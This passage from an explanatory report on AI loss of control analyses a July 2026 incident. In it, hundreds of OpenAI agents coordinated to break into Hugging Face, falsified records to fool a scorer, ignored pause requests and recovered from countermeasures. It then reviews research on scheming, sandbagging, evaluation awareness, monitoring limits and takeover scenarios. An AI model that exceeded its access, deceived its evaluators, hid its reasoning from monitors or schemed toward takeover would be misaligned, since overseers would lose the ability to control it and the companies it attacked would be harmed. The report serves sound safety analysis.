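These conclusions depend heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that took part in the attack. The investigators used it to do most of the reading because they had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. They didn't catch it lying, but they found errors and overly charitable summaries, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. The counts of agents and messages are more reliable than the account of motives.

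### Working as a group

A single agent could have found a flaw in Hugging Face's software, but it is much less likely that one could have done everything the group did in five days.

One agent with a large computing budget became a coordinator and sent about a tenth of all assignments on the message board while it was active. Others specialised in searching for credentials, finding flaws or organising the attack. The agents developed rules for reserving shared resources and objecting to one another's plans. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began signing their messages cryptographically. Agents near the end of their budgets ran experiments that would probably ruin their own chances, so that the others could learn from the results. METR concluded that the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably would not have reached, even if it ran for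 a very long time.

The agents often coordinated poorly. One announced a risky plan, allowed about 40 seconds for objections, and went ahead when none came. Several confidently predicted when their computers would next restart and were wrong. Agents overwrote one another's work and ignored requests to pause. By July 13 the group had still not found a general way to fool the scorer. The model that summarised the transcripts may have made the coordination sound more impressive than it was.

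The group was large because OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and given some of them enough computing power to run for days. Agents that had to pay for their own computers would have had far more trouble assembling such a group, so the incident doesn't show what agents could do once they no longer ran on the company's computers.

### How the attack ended

Early on July 12, many of the agents stopped at the same moment, and all eleven of the leading coordinators METR identified were gone. The investigators think an outside process ended their runs. The attack had largely died down by the time Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day. Some of these agents noticed that their access had failed and decided to wait.

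This is weak evidence of strategic competence. A human intruder who wanted lasting access would expect the owners to notice and would prepare another way in. The July agents did plan for the end of individual runs by passing their notes to newer agents, but the aims METR found in their reasoning were about passing a test. About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified records of what the agent had done, but these were small experiments intended to fool the scorer. METR found no case in which an agent's written reasoning about such tampering showed an intent to deceive people.

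The models also kept running on OpenAI's computers. The agents ran commands and stored files on outside machines, which is different from copying the model itself onto another computer and keeping the copy running. RepliBench, a set of tests that the UK's AI Security Institute published in 2025, divides self-replication into obtaining resources, copying out the model's weights (its learned parameters), installing the copy on new computers, and keeping it running there. The best model at the time managed many of these steps but struggled to pass identity checks and to set up a copy that would last. The July agents showed considerable skill at getting into other people's systems, which would help with the first two steps. There is much less evidence that they could keep a copy running, and a copy would still depend on people for electricity and hardware.

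But agents might not need to leave the AI company's computers. In a personal essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, describes how agents would set up a hidden operation there, which the company would keep paying for. They would interfere with monitoring and recruit newer, more capable models into the group. As the company handed more of its work to these models, the group might come to control the development of later ones. Writing at the end of August, Cotra thought frontier agents would probably be able to establish such an operation within six months.

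Cotra also wrote that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover. Her judgement is mostly about propensities: how many agents cooperated, how ambitious their aims were, and how willing they were to deceive. She accepts that the July agents didn't try very hard to hide or plan for the long term, but thinks they could easily have been sneakier if they had been trying to fool human investigators. One reader replied that "rogue agency" may be the wrong description for a system that is just trying very hard to complete its task. That explanation fits most of the evidence, but it doesn't make the break-in much less serious for Hugging Face. The larger gap in the argument is between hiding for a few days and hiding for months from people who are looking. The July agents had little reason to try the latter, so we don't know whether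 they could have done it.

### Which abilities loss of control would require

The best-known list of relevant abilities comes from the *International AI Safety Report*. According to Stix and colleagues, who compared the 2025 edition with the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, both include deception, self-replication and adaptation, AI research, and situational awareness. The report also lists several other abilities, including working as an agent, persuasion, offensive cyber skill and scheming. In addition to abilities, the Code lists tendencies, such as seeking power and resisting changes to the model's goals.

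The following table sets some of these abilities against the July incident.

| Ability | Evidence from the July incident |
|---|---|
| Working as an agent | Strong; some agents worked for days without human direction |
| Offensive cyber skill | Strong; agents found unknown flaws and combined them |
| Deception | Limited; small tests of falsified records, aimed at a scorer |
| Situational awareness | Mixed; agents reasoned about how OpenAI would score them, but wrongly |
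| Persuasion | Agents talked one another into risky experiments; little evidence about persuading people |
| Self-replication and adaptation | Little; agents used outside machines, but METR's main findings include no copy of a model running on one |
| AI research | None either way |

According to Stix and colleagues' reading of the safety report, the expert consensus in 2025 was that AI systems were not capable enough to cause a loss of control. That judgement is now most outdated for the first two rows of the table. OpenAI now describes its models as powerful, persistent and collaborative enough to exploit weaknesses across several computer systems if safeguards are inadequate. It calls the incident a "warning shot" and expects many other companies' models, including open-weight ones, to reach similar abilities soon.

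We can't combine the rows into a measure of how close the agents came to a loss of control, because nobody knows which capabilities, at what levels, would be enough to cause one. Stix and colleagues identify three questions on which there is no consensus: which capabilities and propensities are necessary, what each capability consists of, and what level of any single capability would be critical. On the second question, for instance, some researchers doubt that a system must be able to copy itself in order to spread and adapt dangerously. A combination of moderate abilities might be enough for a loss of control, but company thresholds usually assess one ability at a time.

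The incident illustrates the last problem. The agents used the message board to share discoveries and computing power that none of them had alone, so measuring each agent separately would have missed what they could do together. A useful threshold for loss of control might therefore have to specify how many agents are running and whether they can communicate, as well as how capable each one is.

### Three degrees of loss of control

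The phrase "loss of control" covers anything from an unwanted purchase to the end of humanity. To give it more structure, Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 publications and found 40 scenarios that met at least one of four existing definitions. Only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic cost. They then distinguished three degrees:

- **Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience but is relatively easy to contain.
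- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage and is difficult, but possible, to contain.
- **Strict loss of control** is as severe as possible and permanent, as human extinction would be.

Stix and colleagues separate deviations from bounded loss of control at a cost of about $1.4 billion. They adjusted this figure for inflation from a 2011 assessment by the US Department of Homeland Security, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it caused losses of at least $1 billion. All 12 scenarios were above the threshold. Eight were cases of bounded loss of control, including power cuts, pandemics and war, and four were extinctions. Stix and colleagues conclude that the literature doesn't use "loss of control" for deviations, so they exclude these from the term.

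They place each scenario on a scale from 0 to 100 with the formula

score = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) ÷ log₁₀(550 trillion)

where $550 trillion is the cost of the most expensive scenarios. An event costing $100 million scores 54 and one costing $1.4 billion scores 62, so a small difference in score can represent a very large difference in harm. Stix and colleagues wanted to measure severity and persistence separately, but they used the same cost estimate for both because the scenarios gave too little information about persistence. Their graph therefore can't distinguish a brief disaster from a cheap problem that nobody can stop. They accept that cost may not be the perfect measure.

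AI agents have deviated from their instructions in ways that required very little ability. An AI coding system deleted a company's production database despite an instruction not to change anything. OpenAI's Operator agent bought something when its user had asked it only to find the cheapest option. Any system with the same access could have done as much damage through a simple mistake.

The break-in at Hugging Face needed far more skill, but it also belongs under deviation. The reported damage looks well below $1.4 billion. The agents obtained limited private data from Hugging Face, and OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or its products. OpenAI also found that the agents had accessed four accounts on four other services, two of them only to read data, and it saw no evidence of wider harm to those services. People regained control, but this took longer than stopping a faulty purchase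 would. The agents recovered from OpenAI's first countermeasures within days and were still breaking into its network a week after the attack on Hugging Face began.

However, the low cost doesn't mean the agents were incapable of more. By July 12 they had administrator-level access to several groups of Hugging Face's servers. One scenario that Stix and colleagues class as bounded begins in much the same way, with an AI system locking administrators out of critical infrastructure. Hospitals and ports slow down, people take the affected systems offline, and the AI resists removal. The July agents differed from that system in what they attacked and what they tried to do once inside. At least part of the difference between a deviation and a bounded case thus comes from propensity and access, so a developer that treats a deviation as proof of modest ability could be badly wrong.

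### How laws define loss of control

An incident can meet one legal definition and not another. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires AI developers to report loss of control as a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or bodily injury. A much broader bill, which US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, would cover a system that operates beyond the scope its operators intended. The table applies these and other definitions to the July incident.

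| Source | Main test | Does the break-in qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | People lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | Yes on a literal reading, since OpenAI could not reliably direct the agents |
| California's Senate Bill 53 | Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury | No; there are no reported injuries |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Among other things, a system operates beyond its intended scope or subverts oversight | Probably, unless the bill's closing words about harm to humanity apply to every item |
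| *International AI Safety Report*, 2025 | AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it | No; people could cut off access and stop the agents |

Stix and colleagues argue against reading the EU Code literally. The Code treats loss of control as a "systemic risk", which must have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread widely, so a deleted database would be unlikely to qualify. They also worry that a definition broad enough to include everyday failures would encourage false alarms and make people sceptical of the serious threat.

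A drawback of the narrower reading, as its proponents acknowledge, is that some deviations may be early signs of something worse, and it can be hard to say afterwards when control was lost. Agents had been leaving one another notes for nearly two months before the attack on Hugging Face. None of those notes did $1.4 billion of damage or would have been reportable as a loss of control under California's rule about injuries, but they were the best opportunity to prevent the break-in. A regulator could solve much of this problem by requiring developers to report unauthorized behaviour by agents without classifying all of it as loss of control.

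### OpenAI's thresholds for cyber skill

The July incident demonstrated cyber skill most clearly, and OpenAI already had thresholds for that ability before the break-in. In its 2025 framework, a model is at the High level if it removes the bottlenecks that limit large-scale cyber operations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It is at the Critical level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal.

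The break-in appears to fit the High level and partly resembles the second version of Critical. No human told the agents to attack Hugging Face or explained how, and they combined several unknown flaws to do it. But they started with exposed credentials, and it isn't clear how well-defended the systems were by the framework's standard. The thresholds also describe what a model can do, while this attack used hundreds of agents sharing their results. The group's performance could reasonably count as the model's, since anyone with enough computing power can run many copies, but the wording is unclear on this point.

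GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI later rated Critical, was not responsible for the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI has said that no model planned for upcoming release took part. The break-in therefore can't be used to confirm Astra's rating, which was a separate judgement.

Researchers can test such skills more safely on a cyber range, a simulated network in which an attacker has to complete many steps in sequence. OpenAI cites AISI's results on these ranges as evidence that models such as GPT-5.6 Sol can increasingly sustain long operations, and it took the July incident to mean that this ability carries over to real systems. That inference is sound, because the agents exploited mistakes and unknown flaws at real companies, so the range results are not just an artefact of simulation. But range scores measure only intrusion, not whether a system could keep what it had gained once the owners started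 fighting back.

### Managing access instead

Stix and colleagues advise developers to start with a system's access and permissions, not its abilities. For every affordance, they recommend that developers ask whether the task needs it, consider every action it would make possible, and give the system only the permissions it needs. Developers should also check, in any setting, whether one failure could spread to connected systems. Stix and colleagues count critical infrastructure, the military and AI research itself as high-stakes settings, where a malfunction is likely to do more harm. They would rule out some uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits.

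The July incident supports this advice and also shows how hard it is to follow. OpenAI had given the agents what looked like a minor ability, installing software packages. The service behind it had internet access and was shared between agents, so they could use it to communicate with one another and reach the outside world. To consider every possible use of the service, OpenAI would have had to anticipate flaws that nobody yet knew about. One commenter on Cotra's essay asked why OpenAI hadn't simply disconnected the machines from the internet. That would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, but a developer that did it everywhere would give up much of what makes agents useful.

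Stix and colleagues expect companies and governments to yield to this pressure eventually, because the reasons to give AI systems wide access will grow stronger as the systems become more capable. Society will then enter what Stix and colleagues call a "state of vulnerability", in which an AI system has, or could get, enough ability and access to cause a loss of control once triggered. The trigger might be a misaligned goal or an ordinary malfunction. Since nobody can permanently rule out both, Stix and colleagues think most paths from this state eventually lead to a loss of control.

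The weak step in this argument is the last one. Even if something eventually goes wrong, a loss of control follows only if the remaining safeguards also fail, and Stix and colleagues themselves think that layered safeguards and emergency plans could hold the danger off indefinitely. In July 2026, hundreds of agents ignored the limits of their task, but Hugging Face could still revoke their access and OpenAI could still stop their runs. The argument requires agents with enough skill or access to make both of those responses fail.

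## Scheming and its dependence on situational awareness

Scheming means behaving well under observation to pursue a hidden goal later. A scheming model would therefore pass its safety tests, and its developer might then give it more work and more access. It would be much harder to notice than the agents that broke into Hugging Face, which did little to hide.

In 2014 Bostrom described an early version of scheming, the "treacherous turn", in which a system cooperates while it is weak and turns against people once it is strong. In 2019 Evan Hubinger and colleagues analysed a similar possibility in machine learning, which they called "deceptive alignment". Ajeya Cotra (2022) and Joseph Carlsmith (2023) wrote longer treatments, and most later work on scheming builds on them.

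### The steps of the argument

During training, a model acquires a goal that its developers did not intend. It knows that they are training or testing it. It works out that behaving well now will serve the goal later, because the developers would retrain it or switch it off if it behaved badly. It therefore behaves well until it has a good chance of achieving the goal.

| Step | Ability it needs | Propensity it needs |
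|---|---|---|
| The model has an unintended goal | Enough planning skill to pursue a goal over time | The goal itself, which must reach beyond the present task |
| It knows that people are training or testing it | Situational awareness | None |
| It infers that good behaviour now serves the goal later | Reasoning about how the developers would respond | None, although the inference is only plausible for some goals |
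| It behaves well now and acts later | Keeping up the pretence and spotting a real opportunity | Willingness to deceive people and to wait |

The argument presupposes situational awareness, because without it the second step fails. A model that had an unintended goal but didn't know anyone was training it would simply pursue the goal. Its developers might see this, and training would penalise the behaviour whenever it earned a worse score.

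None of the four steps requires the model to handle matter or defeat a government. Those abilities matter only when the model finally acts.

### Cotra's story about Alex

In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*, Cotra (2022) makes her case through a story in which a company, Magma, trains a single model, Alex, to do everything a human scientist can do at a computer. People rate Alex's work on many kinds of task, and training adjusts the model so that it earns higher ratings, or "reward".

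Cotra thinks an AI takeover is more likely than not if three assumptions all hold: Magma races to build the most powerful model it can, this training method keeps working as models grow, and the company takes only basic and obvious precautions against a takeover. She doesn't claim that companies will race ahead with so little care.

Alex's training contains plenty of evidence about its own situation, and Alex learns from it. From its ratings, Alex can learn what human evaluators notice and what they miss. Magma wants Alex to do AI research, which requires a detailed understanding of how people train models. The evaluators also teach Alex that it is an AI model, because knowing this makes it a better assistant. Magma could try to censor the evidence, but Cotra thinks censoring enough of it would destroy much of Alex's commercial value.

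Cotra treats situational awareness as a spectrum. A character in a video game has none. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, could say that it was a language model but could not consistently use that knowledge to predict text about its own design. A dog may understand that it is less likely to be scolded if it steals food while nobody is looking. A student who knows how the professor's politics affect the marks is further along. Cotra expects Alex to understand its position even better than the student does.

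Alex then "plays the training game", doing whatever earns the most reward, including looking safe and deceiving its evaluators when deceit would earn more. Cotra imagines the Catholic Church training Alex in the 1400s. If Alex discovered that the Earth goes round the Sun, it would probably earn more reward by hiding this than by reporting it. Modern evaluators also have blind spots, even if they can't identify them. Honesty could at best earn as much reward as deceit, and only if Magma had removed every situation in which Alex could tell that deceit would earn more.

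In the laboratory this does limited damage, comparable to what flatterers and advertisers do. The danger comes when Magma puts hundreds of thousands of copies of Alex to work on research, the world changes faster than people can follow, and human control weakens. Alex can then take permanent control of its reward. Most other goals Alex might have would also be easier to achieve without human interference.

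Alex doesn't need to have planned this from the start. A model that cared only about reward would behave well while people controlled the reward and might turn on them when they no longer did. But the scenario requires Alex to be very capable. Cotra assumes that many copies of it could together defeat all of humanity, so her conclusion about takeover doesn't apply to a model that merely recognises when people are testing it.

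### Carlsmith's conditions for scheming

Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, uses the word more narrowly. A model may pretend to share its developers' aims simply because this earns reward on the task at hand. For Carlsmith, a schemer performs well in training as part of a plan to gain power later, either for itself or for other AI systems. He sets three conditions:

- The model has situational awareness. It understands that it is a model in training and what the training rewards.
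- It has a goal that reaches beyond the "episode", the period over which training directly pushes the model to care about the consequences of its actions.
- It believes that doing well in training will help it or other AI systems gain power, and that this will serve the goal.

These differ from the three conditions in his earlier definition of an APS system, where strategic awareness concerns the effects of having power, not the model's own training.

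Suppose developers reward a model for the gold coins it collects within ten minutes. The model might learn the goal of collecting as many coins as possible in ten minutes, or as many as possible over all time. Both goals could earn the same reward, so training might leave the unlimited goal in place. But training would penalise that goal whenever the model gave up coins within the ten minutes to get more later. A situationally aware model could avoid the penalty by collecting as many coins as it could during training.

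Carlsmith gives a subjective probability of about 25% that a model would scheme, meaning that it would perform well in substantial part to gain power. The estimate is conditional on developers using the standard methods of the time to train a goal-directed, situationally aware model that is somewhat better than humans, and training it on varied, long tasks in the real world. It is not an estimate of the chance of a catastrophe, and he did not apply it to the models of 2023.

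Carlsmith is concerned mainly because many different goals could lead to scheming. If good performance is a reliable route to power, a model that wanted paperclips and a model that wanted staples would both have reason to perform well. Far fewer goals would make a model perform equally well for reasons unrelated to power. He doesn't infer from this that scheming is the most likely result, because training might favour some kinds of goal over others, just as someone who lives near ten Chinese restaurants and one Mexican restaurant may still eat Mexican food every week.

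He also gives reasons why scheming might not be worthwhile. In one example, a trillionaire offers an altruist a fortune to stack bricks in a desert for a million years. The altruist could give the money to charity, but a machine would adjust his brain throughout to make him stack bricks better, and he might come out caring about bricks and not about charity. Similarly, good performance might not protect a model's goal, because training would keep changing the model. Schemers also have to put effort into working out why they should perform well and looking for chances to act, and training might select against models that waste effort this way.

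### Hiding a goal and achieving it

Scheming takes much less ability than takeover, since a scheming model waits because it could not yet succeed. To begin scheming, a model has to understand that people oversee it and would respond badly to open misbehaviour, but it may need to know little else about its circumstances. Carlsmith points out that a model could be unsure which company was training it, or in what year, and still conclude that it would probably do better by performing well and gathering power and information later. The strict definition of situational awareness in *Taken out of context*, which requires technical knowledge of how developers make such models, may therefore require more than a schemer needs.

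Carlsmith compares a schemer with a model that cares only about reward within the episode. Suppose no AI system could take over for at least six months, and the episode is shorter than that. The reward-seeking model has no reason to help prepare a takeover. If it learned that other AI systems were planning one, it would have a reason to report them if doing so earned reward. A schemer, however, might start preparing at once. Good evidence that takeover is far off therefore reduces the immediate danger, but it doesn't show that current models aren't scheming.

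A model that can hide its goals but cannot yet take over also has less reason to scheme. Carlsmith imagines a case in which GPT-8 could take over but GPT-6 could not. GPT-6 would have to influence the goals of GPT-7, which would then have to influence those of GPT-8, while people watched every stage. Any of these steps might fail. GPT-6 might still scheme if its goal were very ambitious or if behaving well meant giving up almost nothing. It might also expect later models to share similar goals or to reward it for its help. But Carlsmith thinks the risk grows as models become more powerful, since they are better placed to escape or take over. Models may therefore be able to scheme well before most of them have a good reason to.

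A schemer could do harm that goes beyond hiding but falls short of takeover. Carlsmith worries most about "early undermining", in which fairly early AI systems work against people's efforts to control later ones. A model might "sandbag", or deliberately perform below its ability, when developers ask it for help with safety research. For example, they might ask for a mathematical proof that they could check but couldn't find themselves. A reward-seeking model would have a strong reason to produce the proof, but a schemer might say it had failed, and the developers couldn't easily tell whether it was lying. This kind of sabotage requires real research skill, but far less capability than an open contest with humanity would.

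Waiting also requires the model to keep its goal through further training, behave consistently over a great many conversations, and tell real opportunities from traps. Clumsy schemers would probably give themselves away. Cotra adds that if the developers penalise the failed attempt, training may make the model more patient instead of making it honest, and later warning signs would be harder to see.

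### Scheming inability and harm inability

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause unacceptable harm in a particular setting. Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, work out what such a case would look like for this threat. Their definition of scheming is broader than Carlsmith's, because it includes models that begin to scheme during use and not only in training. They split the risk into three factors:

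P(unacceptable outcome from scheming) = P(can scheme) × P(will scheme, if it can) × P(unacceptable outcome, if it schemes)

Every factor is necessary, so a developer can argue that the total is low by showing that any one of them is very low.

A *scheming inability* argument concerns the first factor. To scheme, a model given a goal and a strong incentive to do so would have to realise that someone with opposing aims oversees it, and then play along, get round the oversight or change the overseer's aims. If a model cannot do this even when testers encourage it, it is not a schemer.

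A *harm inability* argument, which concerns the third factor, is that the model could not cause the unacceptable outcome even if it were scheming and nobody tried to stop it. The relevant tests measure abilities such as hacking, self-replication, sabotaging AI research and persuading powerful people to take extreme actions. Situational awareness doesn't give a model any of these skills.

With invented numbers, we can see how either argument could support a safety case alone.

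| Invented case | Can scheme | Will scheme if it can | Unacceptable outcome if it schemes | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unable to scheme, but otherwise dangerous | 0.001 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Able to scheme, but unable to do much harm | 1 | 0.25 | 0.0004 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Able to do both | 1 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 1 in 10 |

The second row describes a model that passes every test of situational awareness. Its developer can no longer use the scheming inability argument, but the total risk is still low because the harm inability argument still holds.

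In practice, though, harm inability is harder to argue once a developer can no longer show that its model is unable to scheme. The argument rests on capability tests, and a model that can scheme might deliberately fail them. If the developer can rule out scheming, it can take a low score on a hacking test more or less at face value, provided the testers tried hard enough. Otherwise, it also needs evidence that the model was not sandbagging. Balesni and colleagues suggest monitoring the model for signs of sandbagging, or training it on examples of good performance and checking whether its scores jump.

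How well monitoring works depends on where the model reasons. Balesni and colleagues thought monitoring could handle scheming that is plainly visible in what the model writes, would struggle with scheming that the model disguises in its writing, and could not yet handle scheming that never appears in its writing. In late 2024 they judged that frontier models were on the verge of being able to scheme, but only in a way that people could easily oversee with dedicated effort.

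A harm inability argument may also hold for a model in one job but not in another. A model with superhuman powers of persuasion couldn't use them if its only task were to sort documents into categories, with no space to write anything else. The argument would fail if the same model had an email account.

When neither inability argument holds, a developer can still argue that its safeguards would stop the model. Balesni and colleagues propose testing this with a "red team" that plays the part of a scheming model and tries to defeat the safeguards. The result is convincing only if the red team is better at this than the model, and Balesni and colleagues knew of no reliable way to show that. They also thought it too early to rest a safety case mainly on the claim that a model is not inclined to scheme, because researchers didn't agree on how to demonstrate it.

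A successful scheming inability argument doesn't show that a model is safe in every respect, because a person could train a harmful plan into a model that could never have devised it. Hubinger and colleagues did something similar in 2024 when they trained "sleeper agents", models that insert security flaws into code under certain conditions.

### Google DeepMind's instrumental reasoning levels

Most company thresholds for dangerous capabilities concern a model's ability to help human attackers or to hack. In February 2025, Google DeepMind added two levels to its *Frontier Safety Framework* that address scheming. Both concern instrumental reasoning, the ability to work out which intermediate steps would serve a goal.

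A model reaches level 1 when it has enough situational awareness and stealth (the ability to get around basic oversight) that, without extra safeguards, the company cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control. It reaches level 2 when the company cannot rule this out even while monitoring the relevant outputs, including the model's written reasoning.

The two levels roughly separate reasoning that people can monitor from reasoning that they can't. For level 1, the company proposed automatic monitoring of the model's written reasoning. By definition, that monitoring would not be enough at level 2, and the framework left further safeguards to future research.

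The company can apply both levels without evidence that a model has a hidden goal, which is hard to test for. But as with the biological thresholds, a verdict of "cannot rule out" partly reflects the company's uncertainty. The levels mark where a scheming inability argument stops working, and they are a poor measure of harm inability, since a model could evade basic oversight and still lack the skills to cause much harm.

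### Tests of situational awareness

Early evidence of situational awareness came from asking models about themselves. When Carlsmith was writing, GPT-4 would answer that it was a language model trained by OpenAI, but he thought it was unclear whether this was part of its model of the world or just the right response to a familiar question.

In *Me, Myself, and AI* (2024), Laine, Chughtai and colleagues tested this knowledge more systematically with the Situational Awareness Dataset, which has more than 13,000 questions in seven categories. Some ask models for facts about themselves, while others test whether they can recognise their own writing or distinguish public use from training or testing. All 16 models did better than chance, but even the best, Claude 3 Opus, was far below the human baseline on some tasks. Models trained as assistants did better than the raw versions of the same models,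 though not on tests of general knowledge. Assistant training thus seems to have taught models about their own situation, as Cotra had expected.

These results are now mainly of historical interest. They also cover only part of what the scheming argument requires, because a model might answer questions about itself correctly but never use that knowledge when it acts.

In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested more directly whether models can use situational awareness. They built eleven tests of whether a model can work out and exploit facts about itself and its surroundings, and five tests of whether it can reason about oversight and get around it. They intended the tests to support a scheming inability argument, in which failing them shows that a model is almost certainly unable to cause severe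 harm by scheming in real use. None of the models they tested in 2025 showed concerning levels of either ability.

That finding soon became outdated for situational awareness. In November 2025, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 3 Pro solved three of the situational awareness challenges almost every time, while no earlier model had solved them consistently. It did about as well on the stealth tests as its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The two abilities can evidently improve at different rates, and a single score for "scheming ability" would hide this important difference.

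Other researchers have counted how often models notice that they are being tested, which is known as evaluation awareness. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that it rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental OpenAI training run. This tenfold rise suggests that evaluation awareness can grow quickly as a by-product of training. The figures don't measure how often models in general recognise tests. Such counts also usually rely on a model's written reasoning, so they would miss a model that recognised a test without mentioning it there.

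By February 2026 the problem was affecting routine safety work. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio and colleagues warned that dangerous capabilities might go undetected before release because models recognised tests and exploited loopholes in them.

### Whether recognising a test is a sign of danger

A sceptic can accept all these results and still deny that they are evidence of hidden goals. Safety tests often look artificial. For example, a fictional company leaves a secret in an obvious place, an email arrives at a convenient moment, and the model has exactly the tools it needs to misbehave. Models' training data also includes a great deal of writing about AI safety tests. A model might label such a scene as a test in the same way that a spam filter labels an email as spam, which doesn't require any scheming.

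Carlsmith doubts that we should dismiss a model's self-knowledge as memorised. If a model uses the claim "I am GPT-4" as coherently as something that understood it would, he thinks we should assume by default that it has something like real understanding. That is reasonable, but it answers only half of the objection. A student who understands that she is sitting an exam may have no plan beyond passing it. Likewise, a model's real understanding of its situation would establish the second step of the scheming argument, but the first step, the unintended goal, would remain as uncertain as before.

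Hadshar also treats situational awareness and misaligned goals as separate conditions. In 2023 she found the evidence for dangerous power-seeking "concerning but inconclusive" and knew of no public example of an AI system seeking power for a misaligned goal. The agents in the July 2026 incident sought access they had no right to, but their written reasoning was mostly about passing a test, which resembles Cotra's training game more than Carlsmith's scheming.

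The sceptic's objection does not make the tests reliable. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the situations it takes to be real and never in those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 80% of the tests, it will misbehave in only 2% of them, and the developer will underestimate the problem by a factor of five. This would happen whether the model was hiding a goal or had picked up a habit of being careful in scenes that look like tests. The developer could also overestimate the problem, because a model that treats an artificial scene as a game might do things there that it would never do in real use.

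There is experimental evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test. Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, taught OpenAI's o3 to reason about a set of rules against scheming before it acted. The share of tests in which it took covert actions, such as withholding relevant information, fell from 13% to 0.4%. But they also found that covert actions were rarer when a model's reasoning showed awareness of the test than when it did not, and they could not rule out that this awareness caused part of the improvement. A developer should therefore not assume that the rate in real use would be 0.4%. The experiment also doesn't show that o3 had a lasting hidden goal.

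Evaluation awareness is good evidence that a model's other test results deserve less trust, though it is poor evidence that the model is dangerous. A developer that relied on good behaviour in tests has less reason to believe the model is safe, even if the model is harmless.

Balesni and colleagues argue that a model's failure to spot artificial scenarios doesn't prove that its good behaviour is sincere. The model might believe that an opportunity to misbehave is real but consider it too risky. It might also misbehave so rarely that the tests miss it. If a model misbehaved in one of every 10,000 opportunities, a set of 1,000 test scenarios would have only about a 10% chance of catching it even once. Over a million opportunities in real use, it would be expected to misbehave about 100 times.

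Some tests work better when the model understands its situation. Carlsmith proposes "honest tests", in which developers actually make bad behaviour the most rewarding option and give the model credible evidence of this. A model that cares only about reward should then show what it is willing to do, since it gains nothing by holding back. A schemer may hold back because it expects to gain more later and the developers don't know what to offer it. Accepting the offer therefore reveals something about a model's motives, but a model that declines might be either honest or a schemer waiting for a larger gain.

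## AI systems that speed up AI research

Loss of control and scheming would both be more dangerous if AI systems had abilities they now lack. One argument for expecting such abilities is that AI systems will do the research that produces them. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines", and he thought an "intelligence explosion" would certainly follow. In the current version of the argument, the first system needs only to be good at AI research, not ultraintelligent. It helps build a better system, which does better research, and later systems acquire the hacking, planning and persuasion skills that the first one lacked.

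An AI system needs less capability to start speeding up AI research than to cause the harms at the end of that process. AI research consists of writing software, choosing and running experiments, and interpreting the results, all of which a system can do through a computer. It doesn't have to win people over, outwit an opponent or handle physical objects. Beyond the ability to do the research, it mainly needs computing power, which its developer already provides. It doesn't need a hidden goal, because the developer wants it to do this work.

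Faster research could be dangerous even if no AI system ever sought power. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI able to replace human researchers would probably produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade. To illustrate this, they imagine the last hundred years happening ten times faster. In that scenario, about 200 days separate the discovery of nuclear fission from the first test of an atomic bomb, and the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours. Human thought and political institutions would not speed up to match, so people would have much less time to deal with the dangers the paper lists, which include new weapons and attempts to seize power as well as AI takeover.

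### Assistance, automation and a self-sustaining loop

People call this process "recursive self-improvement", but they use the term for at least three situations:

- **Useful assistance:** AI systems make human researchers more productive, for example by writing and debugging their code. People still choose the questions and judge the answers.
- **Full automation:** AI systems can make technical advances without human help, at least as well as human researchers and at no greater cost.
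- **A self-sustaining loop:** each improvement in AI speeds up the next one so much that progress keeps accelerating, even if the number of human researchers and the supply of computing power stop growing.

The definitions of full automation and the loop follow *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which tries to work out when a loop would occur. The paper points out that full automation is not enough to produce one. If the difficulty of making discoveries grows faster than the AI researchers' ability to make them, progress will slow down even with no humans involved. Good's "unquestionably" was therefore too strong. A loop also doesn't strictly require full automation, since AI that did most of the work might speed up research enough.

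In a research note for METR (2026), two of these economists describe the confusion over the term "recursive self-improvement". Some writers apply it to any feedback from better AI to further improvement. Others reserve it for improvement without human involvement, or for growth faster than exponential. People who agree on the facts can therefore disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun.

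### The condition for a loop

Suppose that AI systems do all the research and run on a fixed amount of hardware. They improve software efficiency, the amount of AI work that the hardware can deliver. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can do twice as much research per month. Suppose also that efficiency grows as a power of all the research effort so far:

software efficiency ∝ (cumulative research effort)^r

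The exponent r measures how well research pays off. Each successive doubling of cumulative effort then takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the last.

With r = 1.2, doubling effort multiplies efficiency by 2^1.2, or about 2.3. The next doubling requires twice as much new research, but the computers now do research 2.3 times as fast, so it takes 2 ÷ 2.3, or about 0.87, times as long. With r = 0.7, doubling effort multiplies efficiency by only about 1.62, so the next doubling takes about 1.23 times as long. The table assumes the first doubling takes a year.

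| Doubling of effort | Months needed if r = 1.2 | Months needed if r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 12 |
| Second | 10.4 | 14.8 |
| Third | 9.1 | 18.2 |
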